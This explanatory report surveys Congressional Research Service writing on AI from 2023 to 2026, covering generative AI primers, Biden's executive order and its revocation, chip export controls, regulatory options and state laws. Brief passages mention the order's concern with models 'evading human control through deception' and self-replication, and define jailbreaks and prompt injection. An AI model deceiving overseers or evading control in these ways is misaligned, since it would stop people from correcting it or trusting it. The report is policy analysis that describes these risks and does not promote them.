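# Congressional Research Service Analyses of Artificial Intelligence, 2023 to 2025

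## What is the Congressional Research Service, and what did it write about AI?

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the part of the Library of Congress that does research for members and committees of the U.S. Congress. It serves both parties in both chambers, and its analysts lay out options without recommending one. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, CRS began writing about generative AI, which produces new content, such as text, images or code, in response to a prompt. Over the next three years, it also covered President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and its revocation, export controls on AI chips, proposals to regulate AI, state AI laws and copyright. Most of these documents are public and carry dates and version numbers, so they record what Congress's own staff told it about AI and when.

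### How CRS works

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) describes itself as shared staff that helps Congress at every stage of lawmaking, from the thinking before a bill is written to the oversight of a law in force. Much of this help is private, including memoranda for a single office, briefings for members and answers to individual questions. In its statement of values, CRS promises work that is confidential, authoritative, objective and nonpartisan, and it puts its products through several layers of review. To remain nonpartisan, its analysts write that Congress "might consider" an action, often with an objection attached, whereas a think tank would write that Congress should take it.

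CRS's public documents are a small part of its work. In *Statement of Robert Randolph Newlen*, Newlen (2024), as CRS's director, told House appropriators that CRS received more than 76,000 requests from Congress in fiscal 2023. It produced nearly 1,200 new products and about 1,800 updates to existing ones that year.

The letters before a document's number show its type. An R marks a CRS Report, the longest kind. An In Focus (IF) is a briefing of about two pages, an Insight (IN) is a short note on a current development, and a Legal Sidebar (LSB) is a short legal analysis by CRS attorneys. CRS also publishes infographics, videos and podcasts. When analysts revise a document, they keep its number and give it a new version number. IF12426, the In Focus on generative AI, had reached version 5 by April 2025.

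For most of its history CRS wrote for Congress alone, and outsiders got its reports from friendly congressional offices or private archives. In March 2018 Congress passed an appropriations act, Public Law 115-141, that required a public website for the reports. According to a library catalogue record for Harris and Jaikaran (2023), *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, the site gives access to all versions since 2018. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Congressional Research Service [CRS] Reports*, a private archive that no longer adds new documents, describes the official site as holding "many but not all" of the reports.

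CRS can also withdraw a document from public view. Harris (2024), *Artificial Intelligence*, is a directory of CRS's AI experts. A university library's record lists it as withdrawn from the federal depository library system and unavailable as of February 2025. CRS still referred congressional readers to the directory that month and again in November 2026, so apparently only the public lost access.

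### Demand from Congress

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held one of the first major AI hearings after ChatGPT's release. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) told its clients that witnesses asked for licensing and transparency rules and that members called for a new federal agency. In September, technology executives testified before the same subcommittee, and the next day Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others met privately with senators. According to TribLive, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said afterwards that the parties agreed Congress should play a role in regulating AI but disagreed on how.

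That meeting opened the Senate's AI Insight Forums, nine closed sessions that ran until December. Looking back on the series, Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer was calling the drafting of comprehensive bipartisan legislation "exceedingly ambitious". In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap that left most of the drafting to the regular committees. The House also had a bipartisan task force, whose December 2024 report contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations.

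CRS published its three main primers on May 23, June 9 and August 4, 2023, all before the first Insight Forum.

### The data privacy primer, May 2023

Kristen Busch, an analyst in science and technology policy at the Congressional Research Service, wrote the first of these reports, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Data Privacy* (2023), numbered R47569. It is eight pages long and assumes no prior knowledge. To show what the new tools did, Busch used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of the Library of Congress in the style of Van Gogh, and ChatGPT to write a short poem about the building.

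The explanation of the technology is mostly about data. Training means giving a model data to learn patterns from, and fine-tuning means training it further on new data or otherwise adjusting it. To show the scale, Busch cited OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which learned from about 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) and had over 175 billion parameters. Busch also wrote that ChatGPT's underlying model was trained in part on more than 45 terabytes of text. That figure is the size of the raw web crawl, which was filtered down to about 570 gigabytes, according to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

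Busch mentioned misinformation, copyright and non-consensual sexual imagery but focused on privacy. Developers gather most training data by scraping public web pages, typically without anyone's consent, and few disclose exactly what they collected. An investigation by the Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI found state voter registration records in one widely used dataset. Models can also reproduce personal information from their training data, including names, phone numbers and addresses. After a model is released, there is a separate risk that someone may tell a healthcare chatbot about an illness without realizing that the company can store the conversation and train on it.

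American law covered little of this. Busch explained that Congress had passed privacy laws for particular industries and kinds of data, such as finance, health and children's online services, but no general law on personal data. Some state laws let people see or delete the data a business held on them, but several exempted publicly available data, which is what scrapers collect. No federal law banned scraping public websites, and some courts had held that the main anti-hacking law did not apply to it.

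Busch described several ways Congress could address these gaps, along with their weaknesses. Lawmakers could require companies to notify people or get their consent before using their data, though some scholars doubt that notice and consent work. They could require an opt-out, but this may do nothing for data already on the open web. They could require companies to delete data on request, which most leading chatbots did not offer at the time. They could limit scraping, but this would also affect the journalists and researchers who depend on it. Congress could also fund privacy-preserving research, though Busch warned that smaller models trained on less data may turn out more biased.

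### The In Focus on generative AI, June 2023

Laurie Harris, another CRS analyst in the same field, wrote most of what CRS published on AI in general. Harris's two-page *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, IF12426) explains where the technology came from. Older text generators, called recurrent neural networks, were slow to train and lost track of context over long passages. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, which uses a technique called attention to detect how pieces of text relate to each other, even when they are far apart. Transformers train faster and improve as developers add data and computing power. Harris defined a model's parameters as the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, a clearer explanation than any in the privacy primer. The paper's statement that transformers process whole sentences instead of going word by word is imprecise,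 because a GPT-type model takes in its prompt all at once but still writes its answer one piece at a time.

Harris then told Congress that generative models have "capability overhang", meaning hidden capabilities that developers and users did not anticipate and that emerge as the models grow larger.

The June text describes risks that were in the news at the time. Models generate false statements, which can spread misinformation, and they can amplify biases in the internet text they are trained on. Schools and scientists were unsure how to tell honest use from cheating. Some jobs might disappear. Many products may be built on one general-purpose model, so a security failure in that model can affect all of them.

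Harris sorted the questions for Congress into five groups:

- bias and ethics, including whether to restrict generative AI in settings such as mental health therapy;
- testing and transparency, including whether to require independent tests of closed models such as GPT-4;
- effects on the economy and the workforce;
- research and competition, given that only large firms could afford to train the biggest models;
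- oversight, and above all whether federal agencies had the powers and resources for it.

### The overview for the 118th Congress, August 2023

*Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a twelve-page report numbered R47644, covers the whole field rather than only generative AI. It starts with the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and the "summers and winters" that followed, then discusses what counts as AI. Software that automates routine office tasks by fixed rules is a disputed case because it does not learn. The report then covers three sectors. In health care, a flawed system in wide use could injure many patients. In education, some teachers were using chatbots to plan lessons, while some school systems banned them. In national security, unclassified Pentagon spending on AI had grown from just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 to about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2023, and Harris quotes congressional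 testimony that AI could help design advanced biological weapons.

"Capability overhang" appears here too, but now means capabilities that researchers "have not uncovered or thought to test for yet". The difference matters for policy because if new abilities arrive with size, as in the June text, legislators should watch the next, larger model, whereas if the abilities are already present but unnoticed in a model on the market, that model needs more testing. A staffer who read both documents that summer would have had trouble telling which problem CRS meant.

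The counts of AI-related bills in the 118th Congress also differ slightly. In June, Harris put the number at 50 or more. The August report gives at least 40, based on a June 23 search that found 94 bills, of which 22 were mainly about AI and 18 had provisions on it. The August count left out bills that only mention the term, which may explain the difference. None of the 94 bills had become law, compared with six of 235 in the previous Congress.

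Harris contrasted the European Union's draft AI Act, which scales its requirements to risk, with proposals to regulate AI sector by sector. Technology companies and the US Chamber of Commerce were asking for rules, but Harris noted that some analysts suspected the companies of wanting rules that suited them. The closing questions, broader than those of June, are how Congress could support innovation while limiting harm, whether the existing federal bodies were enough or AI needed a new agency, and whether the government should help academics and startups get the computing power they lacked.

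None of the three primers discusses whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems. Several hundred researchers and company leaders had warned of extinction from AI in a public statement in May 2023, so the idea was not obscure by August.

### What changed by April 2025

Harris revised the In Focus several times. Version 5, the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came 22 months after the first version, and comparing the two shows how much the subject had changed.

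| Subject | June 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected abilities | "Capability overhang" | "Emergent abilities", with the same definition |
| Size of recent models | Hundreds of billions of parameters | Hundreds of billions or trillions |
| Models in the foreground | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard, Bing Chat | Models that combine text, images, audio and video; reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 |
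| Security | Failures that spread to products built on a model | Also jailbreaks, prompt injection and user data on foreign servers |
| Cost of training | Over $4.6 million for GPT-3 | Millions to tens of millions of dollars |
| Competition | Large firms against startups and universities | Also the United States against China |

The new term, "emergent abilities," is better because it names what the June definition already described. The 2023 text did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, or prompt injection, which hides malicious instructions in material that looks harmless. By 2025, Harris could also report real cases of error, including one in which a judge threw out expert testimony over fake information from an AI tool.

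The tone on AI progress also changed. In August 2023, Harris repeated the view in Stanford's AI Index that yearly gains on many benchmarks were still "marginal". The 2025 In Focus cites the next edition of the Index, which reported that language models had surpassed human performance on traditional English-language tests.

The questions for Congress barely changed. The title went from "Questions" to "Considerations", and Harris added a point on whether industry's self-assessment is adequate. But the five groups of questions are the same, and the ones about agencies' powers and resources, which Congress had not answered, are worded almost exactly as they were in June 2023.

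### The range of CRS's work on AI

The Congressional Research Service (2024) had a list of its AI products by November 2024. The next version, *Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2025), is dated February 12, 2025 and has 42 entries in nine groups. Seven entries are general overviews and six cover generative AI. Other groups cover defense, elections, finance, facial recognition, the right of publicity (control over the commercial use of one's name or likeness), and a mix of sectors from health care to patents. The four entries on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 are under a heading with a notice that the order had been revoked three weeks earlier.

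By November 20, 2026, the list had become a CRS Report, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), numbered R48909. It has 75 entries in twelve groups and includes only 20 of the earlier 42. Infrastructure coverage has grown from a single In Focus on semiconductors to a group of ten products, eight of which mention data centers in their titles. The number of defense entries has risen from four to twelve, including one on a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons. New titles cover companion chatbots, AI agents in cyberattacks, and the circular financing of AI investment.

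None of the old general overviews is still listed, including R47644 and its predecessor, R46795. The four products on Biden's order are no longer listed either. R47644 had the 118th Congress in its title, and that Congress ended in January 2025. A 2025 report on regulating AI, R48555, is now listed among the overviews. The privacy primer and the In Focus on generative AI are still listed, though CRS now credits the primer to Ling Zhu and Laurie Harris instead of Busch.

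CRS calls each list a selection, and the 2026 list leaves out products that only touch on AI. A missing title therefore does not prove that CRS withdrew a document or ignored a subject. For example, CRS wrote about export controls on AI chips, but neither list has a title about them.

### Evidence that Congress used the documents

The best direct evidence is a hearing charter, the background paper that committee staff prepare for members. *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), the charter for a House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing on October 18, 2023, lists all three primers and a CRS In Focus on deepfakes under "Further Reading". The link for the generative AI In Focus leads only to a page of CRS search results, so readers had to look for that paper themselves.

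Parts of the charter's background section closely follow Harris's August report, although the charter's footnotes cite nothing by CRS. Both texts introduce ChatGPT as "underpinned by a type of AI called a large language model", and both define AI as a range of technologies, methodologies and application areas, with the same three examples in the same order. Committee staff very probably had the report open as they wrote. They were free to copy it because CRS reports carry no copyright in the United States.

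There is little other evidence. Two days after the hearing, the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023) credited CRS with research reports on the implications of AI, which shows little more than that the committee knew of the reports. Newlen testified that CRS attorneys had advised congressional clients on intellectual property and privacy concerns about AI in fiscal 2023, but did not say how many clients or which ones.

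Confidentiality explains much of the silence. "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS," Director Karen Donfried told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026, at a hearing that was mostly about CRS's own use of AI. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that the service had tried six models over two years to summarize about 1,000 bills, and that less than 3% of the summaries met its standards.

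Members and the witness spoke only in general terms about demand for CRS's work. Bryan Steil said in the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* that congressional staff were starting to expect "richer, more tailored analysis". The only document Donfried named as among CRS's most popular was a directory of people staff can contact to help constituents. Neither the committee's highlights nor FedScoop's account includes a figure for how often anyone in Congress requested or opened an analysis of AI.

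## How did it explain Biden's AI order and chip export controls, and what changed in 2025?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and this one contained so many that they were hard to track. Harris and Chris Jaikaran, a CRS specialist in cybersecurity policy, published a guide to the order, R47843, 18 days later. It is about twenty pages long and mostly tables. CRS last updated it on April 3, 2024.

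### The order as a checklist

Harris and Jaikaran wrote that Biden's order directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions. They grouped the actions by the order's eight policy areas and listed the lead agency and due date for each, sometimes with a short note. Their counts add up to 111, and about half of the actions concern either safety and security or the government's own use of AI.

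| Policy area | Tasks | Example | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 27 | Guidelines for developing and testing AI systems | July 26, 2024 |
| Innovation and competition | 21 | A pilot of shared computing resources for AI researchers | January 28, 2024 |
| Worker support | 4 | A report on AI's effects on the labor market | April 27, 2024 |
| Bias and civil rights | 9 | Guidance on AI in housing decisions | April 27, 2024 |
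| Consumer protection | 9 | A program to identify clinical errors involving AI | October 29, 2024 |
| Privacy | 6 | Guidance on evaluating privacy-enhancing technologies | October 29, 2024 |
| Federal use of AI | 29 | A chief AI officer at each major agency | May 27, 2024 |
| International leadership | 6 | A plan for promoting AI standards abroad | July 26, 2024 |

The deadlines run from November 29, 2023 to June 21, 2025. Harris and Jaikaran wrote that their tables list only tasks with explicit due dates, but eleven of the listed tasks have none. A Justice Department report on AI in the criminal justice system is listed as due on October 29, 2023, the day before Biden signed the order. The year should be 2024. The tables also have no column showing whether an agency had finished a task, which is a bigger limitation for anyone doing oversight. Many deadlines had passed by the April 2024 update,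 but its main change was to replace the draft White House memo on agencies' use of AI with the final version.

Unlike Harris's primers, R47843 ends without considerations for Congress. It notes that the order only encouraged independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to act, and gave them no deadlines. It also connects the memo on agencies' use of AI to two laws Congress had already passed, which mattered more once the order was revoked.

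CRS discussed Congress's options in shorter companion papers. In *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023), Alexandra Neenan and Kelley Sayler noted that any later president could revoke the order, and that Congress could write parts of it into law or cancel them. In *Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Kristin Finklea suggested that policymakers might attach AI requirements to federal grants for criminal justice agencies. In *The AI Executive Order and Considerations for Federal Privacy Policy* (2024), Meghan Stuessy examined personal data that agencies buy from commercial brokers. The order required a review of these purchases, but she found it unclear whether the review would reveal where the data came from.

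### What companies had to report

Most of the order concerned the government, but Section 4.2 also bound private companies. That section relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad powers to compel or reward industry in the interest of national security. Neenan and Sayler thought Biden was most likely using Title VII of the act, which lets the government require companies to hand over information. Companies only had to report, and did not need permission to train or release a model.

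The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", according to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal. This is a broadly trained model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last example covers loss of control, which CRS's 2023 primers had left out. R47843 doesn't give the order's definition, so it leaves out loss of control too.

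A company cannot be sure before training whether its model will have such abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The developer of a covered model had to tell the government about:

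- current and planned training, and how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response.

Before official guidance on red-teaming existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for risks involving biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real events and self-replication.

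Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. This applied to machines in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that maximum, a cluster would reach the threshold for models in a million seconds, or about twelve days, though real training runs are slower.

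R47843, by Harris and Jaikaran, gave congressional staff a less detailed account. The only computing threshold it includes is 10^26 operations, in a note under a table. It also says companies had to disclose "data ownership", but the order required them to report who owned the model weights. The difference matters for security because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. CRS repeated the phrase "data ownership" in 2025.

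### The revocation

President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. By the White House's count, his order rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Neenan and Sayler had raised the possibility of revocation 13 months earlier, and Congress had not written the reporting duty into law. According to the dates in R47843, five tasks were not yet due, including three due on January 22.

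Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23. The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives its purpose as keeping the country's lead in AI, with systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order called for an AI action plan by that summer. It also required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, says officials had to suspend or revise any actions that conflicted with the new policy.

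In its February 2025 product list, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) noted that Biden's AI order had been revoked and warned that its original papers on the order "do not necessarily address" Trump's replacement. R47843 does not include this warning, and its last version still describes Biden's order in the present tense. Someone who found the report through a search engine could easily have thought the order was still in force.

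*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (R48555), published by the Congressional Research Service in June 2025, gives a fuller account. It states that the reporting requirements for developers and cluster owners are "no longer in force". It says that how far agencies' other actions under the order might support the new administration's aims was "to be determined".

Work required by law lasted better. A 2022 law still required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and by January 23, 2025, they had reported more than 1,990 current and planned uses. That April, Trump's budget office issued its own memo on agencies' use of AI, which kept the risk management requirement and pushed agencies to adopt AI faster.

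### Did the threshold pick out the right models?

When Biden signed the order, its threshold of 10^26 operations was more than anyone was known to have used to train a model. Harris and Jaikaran cited researchers' estimates that GPT-4 was just under it. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service cited a May analysis, done about 18 months after the order, in which numerous models had passed 10^25 operations but only Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had passed 10^26.

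Such figures are uncertain. In *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), CRS analyst Manpreet Singh noted that the developers of many large models, including OpenAI's GPT series, did not report how much computing power they used for training, and that there was no standard way to measure it. Singh thought a standard method could help the government regulate AI.

The order told the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly, so the threshold could change. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered many models instead of one, according to the figures CRS cited. CRS warned in R48555 that rules aimed at the technology itself "might be rigid" and might fail to account for risks even in the short term.

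Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, requires agencies to design classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and use them to decide which models are "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service In Focus *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers can voluntarily let the government examine such a model for 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

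CRS noted that some tasks resemble those in Biden's order, but the emphasis had moved from safety, such as making AI follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warned that major developers can decline to take part in a voluntary scheme. It asked whether Congress should require testing before release, and cited a case in which the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

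### How the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 worked

The government has also tried to control AI by restricting chip exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips companies need a license to export to China. Singh's In Focus paper for the Congressional Research Service explained the first set of these rules.

Developers train large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Thousands of them work together, so training speed depends on how fast each chip calculates and how fast the chips exchange data. BIS's October 2022 rule required a license to export a chip to China or Macau if it could do more than 600 trillion operations per second and also transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second to other chips.

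The rule covered the A100 and H100, then the best AI chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer. But it applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by keeping a chip below one of them. In November 2022 it began marketing the A800, which transferred 400 gigabytes per second and needed no license. The H800, a similar substitute for the H100, followed in March 2023. Nvidia had a strong reason to make these substitutes because China had recently accounted for about a quarter of its revenue.

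BIS also tried to stop China from making such chips. Foreign factories using American technology needed a license to produce certain advanced chips for Chinese designers. The rule affected most foreign chip factories, including those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Exporting advanced chipmaking equipment to China also required a license. But Singh noted that Chinese AI companies could still rent the restricted chips through cloud services, and suggested that Congress could give the Commerce Department authority over cloud providers that sell large amounts of computing power.

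Singh's paper is dated September 18, 2023, and BIS rewrote the rule a month later. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), by Karen Sutter, another CRS analyst, describes the new test, which considers a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly its processing power relative to its size. A slower connection no longer exempted a chip from the controls, and the A800 and H800 now needed licenses. The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless used H800s for its language model.

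Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but has fast memory and is well suited to running trained models. In December 2024, BIS also restricted exports of that kind of memory to China. Companies can design chips to fall just below any fixed limit, and Sutter reported that Chinese chipmakers did this too.

### The AI diffusion rule

Chinese companies could also get at advanced chips through other countries. On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which created a licensing system for the whole world. As the Congressional Research Service explained it, the rule put countries into three tiers:

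- The United States and 18 close partners were exempt from licensing.
- Most other countries could buy through data centers that BIS had approved in advance, up to a limit on total computing power for each company and country.
- For China, Russia and North Korea, BIS would presume that it should deny a license.

The rule also covered the unpublished weights of closed models if training had used more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the executive order. The rule was also meant to restrict Chinese access to cloud computing, which Singh had identified as a gap in 2023. Biden's order had already directed the Commerce Department to propose that American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models.

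The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, and rescinded the diffusion rule on May 13. According to Sutter, rescinding the rule ended the proposed controls on Chinese access to third-party computing centers. The administration reportedly planned a replacement, and its July 2025 AI Action Plan promoted exports of American chips, models and software to allied countries.

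### Licenses for sale, and the arguments over them

The second Trump administration first tightened and then loosened the rules on chips exported directly to China. In spring 2025 it required a license for Nvidia's H20. By August it had approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. (CRS dates the H20 approval to August in its main text and July in its timeline.) BIS also imposed a license requirement on chip design software in May, then dropped it in July after China agreed to resume exports of rare earth magnets.

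The Congressional Research Service set out both sides of the dispute for members of Congress. Supporters of looser controls argue that sales help American companies compete and could keep Chinese buyers dependent on them, while restrictions encourage China to build its own industry. Opponents reply that China cannot yet meet its own need for advanced chips, so selling them gives away an American advantage. Some former officials also objected to trading security decisions for money or concessions, which the United States had refused to do when China asked in the past.

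An important question is whether export controls make China more self-reliant than it would otherwise be. Sutter wrote that Chinese policy already aims at self-reliance and shuts foreign companies out as domestic ones catch up, which weakens the case for selling chips to China. China's behavior in 2025 partly supports this. After the H20 approval, Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Sutter thought China might be using such complaints to press for better chips.

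But the controls had many gaps. BIS often listed a company but not its affiliates, and slow rulemaking may have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, but that was still three times the 2014 level.

Although CRS takes no position, none of the options Sutter lists for Congress would loosen the limits on chips. Congress could write the rules BIS has issued since 2022 into law, require more reporting on licenses, or look for further gaps to close. Sutter also raised a legal problem with the 15% payment, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a federal statute forbids BIS from charging fees for export licenses.

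### The 2026 arrangement

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for a 25% payment. The H200 is an upgraded H100, so the government was now willing to license a better chip than the ones it had restricted in 2022.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, a Legal Sidebar of March 23, 2026, describes the policy as of that date. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has considered export licenses for the H200 and similar chips case by case, where it previously presumed denial. An independent laboratory in the United States must first confirm that the chips are within the technical limits. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, they have to enter the United States for the test, and the government collects a 25% import tariff when they arrive.

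CRS's attorneys questioned each part of the legal basis. The law behind the tariff lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security, but this tariff exempts most and perhaps all chips for domestic use, so it looks more like a charge for export licenses. The ban on license fees covers any fee charged "in connection with" an application, and no court appears to have interpreted those words. If the chips enter the country only to be re-exported, the tariff may also be an unconstitutional tax on exports. Supporters can answer that the tariff might apply to some chips that stay in the country, and that Nvidia could avoid it by manufacturing in the United States.

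A court may never settle the matter, because the companies that pay the tariff have little reason to sue. If the government lost, it could deny their licenses. CRS told members that Congress's response might therefore decide, in practice, whether a president can make such arrangements. A pending bill, H.R. 6875, would generally prohibit licenses to export certain chips to China and other countries of concern unless Congress approved them by joint resolution.

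## What options did it set out for regulating AI, and what did it say about overriding state laws?

The Congressional Research Service published its fullest account of AI regulation, R48555, on June 4, 2025. In it, Harris described existing law, compared the United States with Britain, the European Union and China, and laid out options for Congress.

Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since the 115th Congress began in 2017. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills. Harris called the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 arguably the most expansive of these laws, but it mainly coordinates federal research and advice.

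According to R48555, none of these laws gave an agency broad authority over AI or prohibited uses of it. The claim about prohibited uses needs qualifying, because on May 19 Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. R48555 doesn't mention the act, but CRS has a separate Legal Sidebar on it.

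### Three approaches to regulation

Harris sorted federal proposals by what they regulate: the technology itself, its use across sectors, or its use within one sector.

Biden's reporting threshold and the proposed AI Disclosure Act of 2023 were both rules about the technology. The act would have required a disclaimer on anything generative AI produces, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have enforced it. CRS warned that such rules can be rigid, but they can also make oversight more targeted.

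The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill from the same Congress, would have applied across sectors. It would have required large companies to assess automated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or medical care, and to try to reduce any harm they found. Because the bill covered automated systems in general, regulators would not have needed to decide which software counts as AI. Critics objected that smaller companies also sell such systems, including to state and local governments. Harris's alternative was to cover every company and give the smaller ones technical or financial help.

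Harris's examples of regulation within a sector included the AI PLAN Act, which would require a strategy against financial crimes committed with AI, and a bill to set up a task force on AI in finance. Neither would require anything of companies that build AI, so they are weak examples of regulation. Harris gave no arguments for or against the sector approach, even though the House's bipartisan task force had endorsed it.

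### The options for Congress

Supporters of broad federal rules argue that clear laws would help developers plan and increase public trust in AI. Opponents argue that the industry is already regulating itself and that new rules would slow it down while China catches up. The Congressional Research Service also describes analysts who consider this a false choice and want targeted, flexible rules that depend on the application.

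Congress could leave the law unchanged and rely on powers that agencies already have. In December 2023, for example, the FTC accused the drugstore chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly on its customers. Rite Aid agreed to a settlement barring it from using the technology for five years. But the full extent of agencies' powers over AI is unknown. In 2020 the White House budget office asked agencies to describe their authority over AI, and few appear to have published comprehensive answers. Harris suggested that Congress could ask them itself, or have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor, do so. Congress could also require a joint plan that assigns each agency its responsibilities, like the one the government has had for biotechnology since 1986.

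Relying on existing powers adds no new burden on developers, but Harris reported the drawback that states then fill the gap with their own laws.

Congress could instead create new requirements. Proposals include impact assessments, audits by outside firms, and labels on AI-generated content. Some analysts think mandatory audits could create a profession of AI auditors and hold companies accountable without discouraging innovation. Even the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that failing to regulate AI would harm the economy.

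The most demanding proposal in R48555 came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. When Senator John Kennedy asked him at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, what rules he would write, Altman proposed independent audits and an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the license. Analysts warned that licensing could keep startups and open-source developers out of advanced AI. Altman's threshold partly addresses this concern by exempting small models, but a startup that wanted to build a large one would still need a license.

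Another group of options would help developers. Congress could expand the voluntary risk management guidance of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or make permanent a pilot program that gives researchers computing power. It could also create regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision and are exempt from certain rules. One bill would have set up a government-wide sandbox in the White House budget office.

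Finally, Congress could try to align American rules with those of other countries, which could make trade and oversight easier. But governments are competing over AI, and some experts fear a "race to the bottom" in which developers neglect safety to move faster.

### Other countries, and the problem of alignment

Britain, like the United States, relied mostly on existing regulators. Its 2023 policy gave them five principles to apply, including safety, fairness and accountability, without writing the principles into law.

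The EU's AI Act is much broader. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and requires checks on high-risk ones, such as systems that affect access to education or jobs. The largest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The act also presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, pose systemic risks. Some critics told the EU that the act was too weak to protect fundamental rights. Others thought it would keep products off the market, and Meta and Apple had reportedly held some back.

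China had separate rules for deepfakes and for public generative AI services, and its government also funds and directs AI companies. CRS noted that this support might offset the burden of regulation, which complicates the claim that rules alone decide who leads. (R48555 also dates China's rules on labeling AI content to March 2024. They came out in March 2025.)

Harris devoted one sentence to alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human goals and values, writing that the technical challenges "remain" under any regulatory approach and that reliable, scalable solutions are still a matter of research. R48555 also quotes a Stanford report's warning that governments which wait for complete information may act too late to prevent "existential or unacceptable risk". This goes further than CRS's 2023 primers did. But Harris did not explain how an AI system might come to pursue the wrong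 goals, or which of the options would help if it did. The most relevant proposal is a bill to write NIST's AI Safety Institute into law and support safety research.

### State laws and the missing moratorium

By late April 2025, at least 48 states and Puerto Rico had introduced more than 1,000 bills that year containing the term AI, according to a text box on state laws in R48555. As Harris noted, the count includes commemorative resolutions and bills that only set up study groups, so it is a poor measure of how many rules companies must follow.

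In 2024 California required generative AI developers to mark their systems' output digitally and disclose what data they trained on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to test the largest models before release. It would also have let the state sue over specified critical harms, such as those from biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Colorado passed a law on consumer protection, safety and disclosure the same year, then set up a task force that recommended clarifying the law.

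Harris then gave the "patchwork" argument that companies must spend money working out and following different rules in each state, and that small companies have the fewest lawyers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, made the same case to Congress in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. He pointed out that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had also asked Congress to override state AI laws, including Colorado's own.

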